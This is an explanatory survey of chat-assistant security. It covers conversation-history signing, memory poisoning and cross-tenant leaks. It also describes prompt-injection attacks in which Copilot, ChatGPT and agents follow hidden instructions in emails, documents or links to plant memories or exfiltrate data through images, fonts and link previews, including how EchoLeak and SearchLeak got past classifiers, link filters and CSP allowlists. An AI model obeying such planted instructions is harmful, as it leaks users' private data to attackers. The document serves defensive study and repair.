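The browser stores each message with its tag and returns both to the server. The server recomputes every tag and rejects the request if any differs. A tag won't match if the visitor edits a reply, relabels a user message as a system message, or pastes in a genuine reply from another session. The visitor's new message has no tag yet, so the server gives it the user role and signs it.

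Including the turn number in each message's tag prevents replay, the reuse of a genuine message in the wrong place. Suppose the assistant tells a customer at turn 4 that her £40 refund is approved. She then chooses a voucher instead, and at turn 8 the assistant confirms that it has cancelled the refund and issued the voucher. Before her next request, she replaces turn 8 with a copy of turn 4. If the tags cover only the session, role and text, they all still match, because the assistant wrote the copied message in this session. The model then reads a history that ends with an approved refund, and may call the tool that pays it. If the tags also cover the turn number, the server recomputes the last message's tag with the number 8. The result doesn't match the copied tag, which was made with the number 4, so the server rejects the history.

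She could also delete everything after turn 4. The four remaining tags would still be correct, so the server must store the latest turn number for each session and reject a shorter history. If the site lets people edit earlier messages, there may be two genuine versions of turn 5, and she could combine parts of both conversations. Including the previous message's tag when computing each new tag prevents that. Since the server already has to store something for every session, most sites would find it simpler to store the conversation itself. Signing makes more sense for a service that does not want to hold transcripts. With either method, the refund tool should check the shop's own order records and not rely on the conversation.

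The turn number suits conversation history better than a single-use random number would. Old messages come back with every request, so a single-use number would make the server reject honest visitors. Single-use numbers do work for new messages, which should arrive exactly once. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies who sent each new message before it allows any tool calls. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a single-use random number, and the gateway rejects a message that is more than 300 seconds old or repeats a random number.

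The company's signature protects it from visitors who alter the history, but the company has the key and can sign a rewritten history itself. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts, assumes that a user may invent context to blame the service for a bad answer, and that the service may alter or delete what either of them wrote. This matters if a customer and a company later disagree about what the assistant advised.

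### How well integrity checks work

Visitors can't change a conversation history stored on the server, but an attacker who breaks into the database can. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tests defences against this. In the basic version, the orchestrator stores a hash of the conversation after each turn and recomputes it before the next. If the two hashes differ, the orchestrator restores the last clean copy.

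The check caught all 126 altered histories with each of two models and raised no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. Any change to the text changes its hash, so these results were almost mathematically certain and mainly confirm that the software works. Four conventional prompt-injection defences, such as marking off untrusted text with delimiters, caught 10% of the altered histories and raised false alarms in 35 to 50% of clean sessions.

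When the attacker also replaced the stored hash with one that matched the altered text, the check caught none of 20 attacks. A companion study, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), concludes that the hash must use a secret key and be stored where the attacker cannot reach it. A plain hash in the same database as the conversation can reveal accidental changes, but an intruder who alters the text can recompute the hash to match.

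Catching the changes made little difference to the models' answers in this test. The altered histories falsely attributed an untrue claim to the model. Without the check, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the claim in at most 3.6% of its replies and GLM-4.5-Air in at most 5.6%. With the check, the highest rates were 0.4% and 4.7%. Gemini accepted the claim 94% of the time when the current message instructed it to, and a check on the history cannot detect that instruction. Kaya and colleagues' forged messages had much more effect, but they contained orders with a false role, whereas the altered histories in this test contained false facts. The value of an integrity check therefore depends a good deal on what an intruder would write.

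Replies took longer with the check on, by a median of 12% for Gemini and 14% for GLM. Both increases exceeded the 5% limit that the researchers had set in advance. Hashing takes microseconds, but the Gemini delay was almost half a second, so most of that delay probably had another cause, such as variation in the model providers' response times.

### Memory that outlives the session

Many assistants also keep a long-term memory, a list of facts and preferences that the orchestrator adds to later conversations. If Anna tells her assistant that she is vegetarian, it can use that in a restaurant search months later, and a false entry in the memory can affect her searches for just as long.

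Integrity checks help less with stored memory, because a hash shows only that an entry has not changed since the assistant saved it. If an attacker gets the assistant to save a false entry in the normal way, the entry's hash will be valid. In 35 cases from a memory-poisoning benchmark, Giovanny and colleagues' basic check cut the attackers' success rate from 77% to 37%. It flagged only 21 cases, because the other 14 did not alter anything already stored.

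Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, and described it in 2026 in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Copilot saves memories through a tool call, which a document could induce the model to make. In one demonstration, a document made Copilot remember that the user was 102 years old and preferred answers in Mandarin, and it began answering English questions in Mandarin. The only notice of the change was a small "Memory updated" note below the user's message. Documents could also make Copilot delete memories.

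A more serious version used a delay. Rehberger hid instructions in a biography of Albert Einstein. When a user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and ended by asking whether it had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a memory written by the attacker. The delay helped the attack get past Copilot's safeguards, and it meant that Copilot saved the memory after a real message from the user. The memory was an instruction to send any password or code from later conversations to the attacker through a flaw in how Copilot displayed web pages.

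Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025, in this product and in the consumer version of Copilot, where Rehberger had shown similar attacks. It fixed the display flaw on 5 March 2026, so until then a document could still leak data within a single conversation. Rehberger suspects that the memory fixes consist of further model training and filters on incoming text, which would make the attack less likely to work but not rule it out.

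Companies would have found such an attack hard to investigate. Memory was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation, memory actions create no entries in Purview, its auditing system. Administrators can search for and delete saved memories, so they could find the instruction about passwords, but no audit entry would show when Copilot saved it. According to an August 2026 entry on the Microsoft 365 Roadmap, a feature to preserve old versions of memories is in development.

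Businesses have already tried to plant memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found about 50 prompts designed to do this in links sent by email over 60 days. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, and were often hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft does not say how many attempts succeeded, only that the results varied between assistants and over time. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection because the text arrives as a user message. If assistants left the text in the input box until the user pressed send, people would at least have a chance to read it.

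### Forged requests to a memory store

Cross-site request forgery, as in the example of Anna's recipe page, can write to memory without the model making any decision. It requires a URL on the assistant's server that saves a memory when a logged-in browser sends a request to it. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's scenario, the forged memory lists the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet as an institution's verified payment address. The attacker then waits for the user to ask for payment instructions.

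The security company LayerX reports that it found such a flaw in ChatGPT. In its demonstration, a click on a malicious link planted instructions in the user's memory, and ChatGPT later added code from an attacker's server to a script the user had asked it to write. LayerX describes this as executing remote code, but the user still had to download and run the script. The planted memory belonged to the account, so it affected every device where the user logged in. LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw and did not publish the technical details. Its report does not give a date for a fix.

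| Case | How the entry reaches memory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot | Instructions in a document | Demonstrated by a researcher; reported fixed December 2025 |
| "Summarize with AI" links | A request filled in by the link | Attempted by real companies; success rate unknown |
| ChatGPT | Forged request from a hostile page | Demonstrated by LayerX; no fix date published |
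| False payment address | Forged request from a hostile page | Constructed example |

Every request that changes memory or sends a message needs the usual protection against forgery, even if the assistant has no form for adding memories. Office 365 IT Pros' *Two Microsoft 365 Copilot Changes That Just Make Sense* (2026) notes that Copilot's settings menu has no option for adding a memory, so users have to ask for one in the chat. If the chat accepted forged requests, a hostile page could ask for one too.

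That protection cannot stop a document from misleading the model, because the resulting request comes from the assistant itself. Rehberger advises saving a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggesting the memory and waiting for approval. If Anna told the assistant to remember her diet, she would still get vegetarian restaurants, but she would have to approve facts that the assistant inferred.

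Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend recording where each memory came from, and preventing memories from overriding safety rules or decisions about payments. If Anna's employer finds a malicious document after an attack, it can use the record of origin to look for every memory her assistant saved while that document was open. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that filters that examine one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Without a record of origin, nobody can easily trace the stored pieces of such an attack back to their source.

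## Keeping conversations separate from other users and outside companies

Anna's conversations and memories are stored on the same servers as other customers'. Giving each customer a separate machine would cost far more, so an assistant company shares databases, caches and computers among customers and relies on software to keep their data separate. When that software fails, one customer can see another's data. Anna's data can also reach businesses she has never dealt with, because the page she types into often runs code from outside companies that measure traffic or sell advertising.

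### Record numbers and shared databases

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a site where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, built by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh. They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

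Carroll and Curry had more luck with a login page for Paradox staff, which accepted "123456" as both username and password. The account belonged to a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox, so by itself it exposed no real applicants. They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how their application loaded on the employer's side. The browser requested it by number, which was about 64 million. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that applicant, which gave access to the original chat messages.

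The server checked that the request came from a logged-in restaurant account, but not that the applicant had applied to that restaurant. This is the same IDOR flaw as in the example of Anna's conversation 5002. The default password let outsiders exploit it, but a manager at any real restaurant on McHire could have exploited it with a legitimate login. Long random record numbers would have made guessing impractical, but the server would still have needed the check, because without it anyone who found a number in a log or a forwarded link could have opened the record.

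The case also shows the risk of a shared database. One series of numbers covered applicants to restaurants across the site, so a single missing check exposed all of them. A safer design labels every record with its restaurant and has the database block queries for one restaurant from returning another's records. If a programmer forgets the check on one page, the query returns nothing. However, the system must identify the restaurant each query is for, and head-office staff who search across restaurants need an exception, which must also be protected.

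Paradox told Krebs on Security (2025) that the flaw did not affect its other corporate customers, so the separation between McDonald's and those companies apparently held. Passwords may have been weaker protection. Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's device that same June, and that the developer had at one time used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts serving several large companies, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

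Carroll and Curry say more than 64 million applicants were exposed. They seem to have taken this figure from the record number of their own test application. Paradox says the records were chat interactions rather than job applications, and one person may have had several chats. The researchers downloaded five chats containing candidates' information, and Paradox says, based on its records, that no other outsider used the account. The 64 million figure is therefore an estimate of how many records an attacker could have reached. Paradox disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' report on 30 June and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both faults.

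### Cached replies

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The server had correctly identified who was asking. According to OpenAI, the fault was in its cache, a fast temporary store that saves the server from querying the main database for every request.

The server queried the cache through a shared pool of connections. For each request, it took a connection from the pool, sent a query, received the reply and put the connection back. redis-py, the open-source library that managed the connections, mishandled requests that the server cancelled halfway. Suppose the server cancelled Anna's request for her chat history after sending the query but before receiving the reply. The connection would return to the pool with her reply still unread, and the next user to get that connection, Ben, would request his own history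 and receive Anna's.

Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, and Ben would have seen an error message. If he had asked for the same type of data as Anna, the answer would have looked valid and the server would have displayed it. The library had contained this fault for some time, but at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused a surge in cancelled requests, and therefore in misdirected answers.

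OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and later found that, besides titles, the bug may have shown the first message of a new conversation in a stranger's history. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because a recipient had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

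The server also needed to check that the data it returned belonged to the user who had requested it. A permission check at the start of the request would not have helped, since Ben was entitled to see the chat history he asked for. OpenAI added the ownership check after the incident, along with a patch for the library. The check adds little overhead and also catches mix-ups caused by undiscovered bugs.

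### Code containers with a shared package server

Assistants often answer a question by writing and running a program, for instance to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT runs such programs in containers, isolated environments on computers that many users share. A container needs limits on which files it can read and which machines it can contact.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and publish. An early version of ChatGPT's containers separated users from one another, but Embrace The Red found that all of a user's custom GPTs worked in the same container. A stranger's GPT could therefore read or overwrite a file that the user had given to a different one. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

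On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a report by Alexey Bukhteyev that describes a way to cross the boundary between users. OpenAI had blocked the containers from connecting to the internet or to one another. But programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let every container fetch them from one internal server. The server ran JFrog Artifactory, which kept copies of packages from public libraries.

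The server also stored properties, which are labels attached to each package. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the credentials in each container could be used to write properties as well as fetch packages. A program in one account's container could put text in a property, and a program in another account's container could read it moments later. The researchers split longer messages across several properties and reassembled them on the receiving end.

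The network block did not isolate the accounts because it only controlled which machines a container could contact, and both accounts' containers could contact the package server. Data could pass between them through that server without either container contacting the other. The leak depended on what the server would store and for whom, which OpenAI's rule did not control. Tool servers shared by several customers can create the same problem.

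To steal mail through the channel, an attacker also needed a program in the victim's container to put the mail into it. Check Point used prompt injection for this step. The attacker could hide instructions in a shared ChatGPT conversation or in the configuration of a custom GPT. When the victim opened it and asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered but also fetched the attacker's command from the package server. In the demonstration, it then read email through the victim's Gmail connector and left the contents on the server for the attacker's ChatGPT session to retrieve.

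The victim saw a normal answer. The only sign of the theft was a label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. The data at risk depended on what the victim had connected or uploaded, and might have included files in Google Drive or code on GitHub.

Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains the term by saying that the attack persuades the agent instead of abusing a vulnerability, but the attack did both. The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the writable labels were an ordinary access-control flaw. Without them, this attack could not have delivered the mail to the attacker.

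Containers that only install packages need to read them but not label them, so read-only credentials would have closed the channel that Check Point used. A much slower channel might have remained, because when a server saves a copy of each package on first request, its response time reveals whether someone has requested that package before. A separate package store for each account would close that channel too, but the company would have to keep many copies of the same software. The company could also protect against the theft by asking the user before each mailbox search, but Anna would then have to approve even the searches she had requested herself.

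OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the package server out of service, and the channel no longer worked when the report came out. The theft was a demonstration by the researchers, but medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that Check Point traces a later compromise of the AI platform Hugging Face to the same internal service.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same containers, a hidden path to the public internet that a single malicious prompt could use to send out a user's messages and files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. A company that tested its containers only for routes to the internet would find this kind of leak but miss the one through the package server, because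 the stolen mail never had to leave OpenAI's network.

### Advertising and analytics scripts on chat pages

Some outside companies receive users' conversations through code that the assistant's owner deliberately put on the page. Commercial websites commonly include scripts from companies such as Google and Meta to count visitors or find out which advertisements bring in customers. On an assistant's page, such a script runs with the assistant's own origin, so it can read a private conversation.

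*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) measured what such scripts send from 42 AI chat platforms. Twenty-five were general-purpose, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 17 specialised in education, health or law. It found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

The researchers made the measurements from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026. On each platform they used a clean browser and a free account, and agreed to tracking whenever asked. On most of the general-purpose platforms they asked about the weather, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and then switched between the two chats. They asked the specialised platforms more sensitive questions, such as ones about anxiety symptoms and medication or immigration status. They recorded everything the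 browser sent out and searched it for the text of each question and the title the platform gave the chat. They left out companies that only deliver web content, process payments or provide similar infrastructure.

These recordings showed what had left the browser, but not which script had read it or why. To find out, the researchers used VisibleV8, a modified Chromium browser that logs what every script does. They tested nine general-purpose platforms that had leaked data, with separate tests for submitting a question, returning to an old chat, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking a button.

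In the logs, the tracking scripts behaved as they do on any website, and most of them read the page's title. On a shop's website, that title is a product name written by the shop's owner. Chat platforms usually give each conversation its own page and generate the title from the user's question. If Anna asks a legal assistant whether she can change employers on her visa, the page's title might become "Changing jobs on a work visa", and the script sends that title to the advertising company.

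| What the script reads | On a shop's page | On a chat page | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page title | "Men's Running Shoes" | A summary of the user's question | Google Analytics on DeepSeek's rivals ZenoChat and ChatOn |
| Page address | The checkout page | The question itself, if the platform puts it in the address | Google Ads on You.com |
| Text of whatever the user clicks | "Add to basket" | The title of an old conversation in the sidebar | Amplitude on Manus |
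| Visible text and form fields | Product descriptions | The question and other text in the conversation | Microsoft Clarity on Writesonic |

All nine platforms leaked a title when the user returned to an old conversation, because the scripts counted the switch as a visit to a new page. Six had already leaked a title or the question itself when the user submitted a question. An audit that only sent one question would have missed the leaks on the other three. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

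A conversation title about a dentist reveals more when the company receiving it can tell whose it is. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on eight of them a single company received both. The same was true of seven of the eight specialised platforms that leaked. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together in one request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Most of the education and legal platforms that sent email addresses hashed them first, but this gives limited protection because a company that already has a user's address can compute the same hash and match the two.

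Bekos and colleagues show that these companies received the data, but not what the companies did with it. They also did not test whether refusing consent stops the leaks, or what happens on paid accounts and in mobile apps. Because they ran only one session for each type of account, the exact request counts are less reliable than the finding that a platform leaked at all. They may also have undercounted the leaking platforms, since a search for the full text of a question could have missed scripts that shortened or scrambled it before sending it.

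An outsider also cannot identify the leaking platforms from their Content Security Policies. Claude's policy named 56 outside domains, more than almost any other general-purpose platform's, but Claude was not among the 21 leaking platforms. A policy can block scripts from unlisted companies, but a script from a listed company can still read the page's title.

ChatGPT had been sending titles to Meta, and xAI's assistant Grok had been sending them to Google. Both platforms removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper. TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it. Four other platforms passed the report to their staff, and two acknowledged receiving it. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers, and courts had not resolved those allegations when the paper was written. Perplexity was not among the platforms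 the study found leaking.

Several of the platforms promised in their privacy notices not to sell or share user data for targeted advertising. The researchers think the companies may not have realised how much the scripts collect by default. This is plausible, because a standard installation on a shop's website would not cause this problem.

The simplest repair is to give every chat page the same fixed title and keep questions out of its address. Anna could still see her conversations' names in the sidebar, but if she had five chats open in separate tabs, she could no longer tell the tabs apart. Scripts like Clarity could also still read the visible text. Keeping outside scripts off the chat pages stops both kinds of leak. The company can still run them on its public home page, and can count messages on its own server without sending their contents to anyone. It would lose some information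 about which advertisements lead people to use the product. Until a platform makes that change, Anna can block the scripts in her browser.

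## How images, links and style sheets in a reply leak data

A chat page with no outside scripts can still leak a conversation when it displays the model's reply. Replies often contain images, and a browser loads an image by sending a request to the server named in the image's address.

Suppose Anna asks an assistant to summarize her email, and a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to end the summary with an image from the stranger's server and put the latest security code from her mailbox in the image's address. The model writes the summary and adds a line of Markdown, the simple notation that models use for headings, links and images. The page turns the line into an HTML image, and the browser requests it at once. The stranger's server records the requested address in its log, as web servers normally do, and the stranger reads the security code there. This works even if the server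 returns no picture, in which case Anna sees a broken-image icon.

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because it lets pages load images from anywhere and the private text leaves in the request itself.

### The first reports, in 2023

Researchers reported this leak in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in April 2023. Willison (2023) describes Roman Samoilenko's version for ChatGPT, in which a malicious website added instructions to any text that visitors copied from it. If a visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the reply could include a one-pixel-wide image whose address contained data from the chat.

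Bing Chat could read the web page its user was looking at, so an attacker could put instructions in a comment or an advertisement on that page. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which the image appeared only after two more exchanges with the user. The image's address held an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. The fix seems to have relied partly on a new CSP that allowed images from only a few Microsoft hosts. One of them was www.bing.com, which other researchers later used to get data out of a different Microsoft assistant.

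OpenAI received a report of the leak on 9 April 2023 and at first classed it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. That December, it began to fix the leak by checking image URLs before ChatGPT displayed the images. But Rehberger (2024) notes in *Trust No AI* that the mobile apps remained vulnerable, and that the macOS app also lacked the check when OpenAI released it in 2024. Each program loads images with its own code, so fixing the website did not protect app users.

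In his survey, Rehberger lists 11 products in which he found the image leak, including Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat, and calls it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

An ordinary link can also carry private text in its address, but the user has to click it. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and write the results into a link as invisible characters. The link looked normal to the user. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon stopped a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, which makes the assistant less useful for finding documents.

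### EchoLeak and four failed defences

By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had several defences against these leaks. That month Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported EchoLeak, a way to bypass all of them. The demonstration needed only one email to an employee of the target company. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

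Copilot answers a question by retrieving relevant passages from the employee's email, files and Teams chats and adding them to the model's input. The attacker's email therefore had to look relevant to something the employee would ask. Systems of this kind often convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages closest to the question. Aim Labs did not know exactly how Copilot did this, so it wrote one long email with many sections. Each section was written as a guide to a different subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, with the same instructions in each. An employee who asked Copilot about any of these subjects could set off the attack without clicking on anything.

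Microsoft's classifier, which screens incoming text for prompt injection, failed first. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI, and its instructions were addressed to the employee, as in an ordinary office email. It also contained an instruction that the "recipient" not refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot then left it out of its cited sources.

Copilot's filter removed links to outside websites from its replies, but it recognised only one way of writing a link. In Markdown, a writer usually puts the address directly after the link's text, but can also put a short label there and give the address further down, like a footnote. The filter missed this second form, so Aim Labs could get a working link to its own server into the reply, with the most sensitive information in the model's input as part of the address.

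At this stage the employee still had to click the link. An image needs no click because the browser loads it automatically. Markdown images can use the same footnote form, and the filter missed those as well, so the browser tried to load the attacker's image as soon as the reply appeared.

The CSP allowlist blocked that request because the attacker's server was not on it. But the list had dozens of entries, and some covered every subdomain of a Microsoft service. Aim Labs searched the approved hosts for a service that would fetch any URL it was given. It found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an "image" from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server then fetched the attacker's URL, which contained the private text.

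The Teams step is server-side request forgery (SSRF), used here to send data out of a company instead of reaching a machine inside it. Willison (2025) calls it an open redirect, which would mean that Teams told the browser to go to the attacker's address. The difference matters for the repair because a browser also applies the CSP to redirects, and would have refused to load an image from the attacker's server, but it cannot apply the CSP to a request that a Teams server makes itself.

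Microsoft began repairing the flaw in April 2025 and fully fixed it in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it was well placed to look for such requests, but Ravia does not explain how it checked.

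### Style sheets and fonts

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot had started displaying small web pages inside the chat. He later combined this flaw with a planted memory to steal passwords. The preview removed image tags, so a request for a page with a picture from his server showed only the heading.

A web page can also load outside resources through a style sheet, which sets the page's colours, layout and lettering and can give the address of a background picture or a font. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that loaded an outside resource in as many ways as possible. According to Embrace The Red, one of them worked, which showed him that the preview left style sheets in place.

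A background picture still had to come from a host on the CSP's image list. Rehberger found that the list was long and seemed poorly controlled. It included test systems and subdomains of azureedge.net, a Microsoft hosting service where many customers control their own subdomains. Some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames. An attacker who got control of any listed host could receive the data directly, without a service like the one in Teams.

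Leaking data through fonts was easier, because a CSP lists allowed sources separately for each kind of resource and Copilot's font list was even more permissive. It let the browser request a font from Rehberger's own server. In one demonstration, a user opened a Word document someone had shared and typed "hi there" to Copilot. Hidden text in the document made Copilot find an email containing a code and write a page with the code in a font's address.

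Copilot normally showed the page's source code until the user switched to the preview, which should have given the user some protection. In his hidden text, Rehberger also asked Copilot to show the preview, and it reliably did so, so the attack needed no click. He demonstrated it in Word on the desktop and in the web versions of Word and Excel.

He also found that Copilot's CSP depended on where Copilot was running, because the page that contains the assistant sets the CSP. Microsoft puts Copilot in its own chat page, in SharePoint and in Excel, among other places, so the same reply could be harmless in one product and leak data in another. A developer who tested the reply only in the chat page could wrongly conclude that it was safe everywhere.

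Many companies now sell assistants that customers embed in their own websites, and these have the same problem. Rehberger thinks the vendor should tell customers exactly what their pages must block. Having the assistant remove external URLs from its replies would be safer still, since some customers will not read the instructions and others will change their policies later.

Microsoft confirmed the font leak in November 2025 but did not finish fixing it until March 2026, almost five months after Rehberger first reported it.

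### SearchLeak and prompts carried in links

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The one-click attack targets Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that searches a company's emails, meetings and files.

Search engines commonly put the user's query in the page's address, so a link can open a page of results. Copilot Search did the same, but passed the query to a model that could follow instructions in it. An attacker could write a prompt into a link and send the link to an employee. When the employee clicked it, Copilot ran the prompt with the employee's access to company data. As in cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the employee had not intended the request. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block phishing links were unlikely to stop it.

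Varonis had already used the same method against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a third Varonis attack, CoSnitch, which also used malicious links. Microsoft patched it too.

SearchLeak's prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had anticipated dangerous HTML in replies. It wrapped each reply in a code block, which makes a browser show HTML as text instead of acting on it. The protection came too late because of the order in which things happened:

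1. The employee clicks the link, and Copilot Search opens with the attacker's prompt as its query.
2. Copilot searches the mailbox and finds an email titled, for example, "Your security code is 314159".
3. The model starts to write its reply, and the page displays each piece as it arrives.
4. The image tag arrives. The browser adds the image to the page and immediately requests it from Bing.
5. A Bing server requests the attacker's address, which contains the email's title, and the attacker reads the title in a log.
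6. The model finishes its reply.
7. The page wraps the whole reply in a code block, and the image turns into harmless text.

Bing's request might go out just before or just after the model finishes, but wrapping the reply cannot undo a request that has already been sent. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Testers could easily have missed it, because anyone who looked only at the finished reply would have concluded that the protection had worked.

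The CSP would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so the browser sent its request to Bing. The policy allowed images from every subdomain of bing.com, and Bing's search by image fetches a picture from any address in the request. The bing.com entry was already in the allowlist that Ravia had published a year earlier, so anyone who checked that list for other services that fetched addresses, as the Teams service had, could have found the weakness.

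Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, says the company had already fully mitigated the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. It rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. Microsoft lists the flaw as not exploited. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes a proof of concept but reports no observed attacks, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* records no reports of active exploitation after the details became public.

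### The same route six months later

On 3 December 2026, the team that published EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, released three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary request, even if the victim never opens it.

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that in one of the three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot puts the stolen data into an image's address and the browser sends it to the attacker through Bing. The other two use a link to a saved file and code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that the block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, described in Microsoft's documentation, did not hold. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September,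 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

The earliest of these patches came more than three months after Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated, so the June repair evidently left at least one route through Bing open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but the repeated use of Bing supports its view. Microsoft appears to have fixed particular attacks while leaving the general method available.

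### Link previews in messaging apps

People also talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When someone posts a link in one of these apps, the app usually fetches the linked page to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows that these previews can leak data in the same way as images.

If Anna uses Telegram to ask an agent about her email, a stranger's message can induce the agent to reply with a link to the stranger's server that has private text in its address. Telegram requests that address to build a preview as soon as the reply arrives, so the server logs the private text even if Anna never clicks the link. On a page without previews, the text would leak only if she clicked.

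PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this attack in its default Telegram setup. PromptArmor also built a public site that records preview requests, so people can test their own combination of agent and app. Rehberger's 2024 survey had already listed automatic previews in Slack, Discord and Teams as a way for data to leak.

The agent's developer cannot prevent this leak with a CSP, because the request comes from the messaging company's software, not from a page the developer controls. The messaging company designed previews for links that people chose to share, and it has no easy way to tell when a prompt injection produced a link.

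OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews for its Telegram messages, and changing it stopped the leak in PromptArmor's test. Users lose the thumbnails, but that seems a minor loss when an agent can read their mail, so previews should be off by default. PromptArmor would also like messaging apps to let users choose for each chat, so that they could keep previews in conversations with friends. An agent that removed unfamiliar links from its own messages would be safe with previews on or off, but it would be less useful for research.

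### Repairs where the reply is displayed

The published accounts point to three fixes to the assistant's own page. No single one would have stopped all of the main Copilot attacks.

| Attack | Check links and images after parsing | Check before displaying | Remove allowlisted services that fetch addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | No, the filter would still have missed the footnote form | Stops the image but not the clickable link |
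| Copilot fonts | Only if the check covers style sheets | No, the filter ignored style sheets | No, the browser contacted the attacker's server directly |
| SearchLeak | No, if the check still comes last | Yes | Yes |

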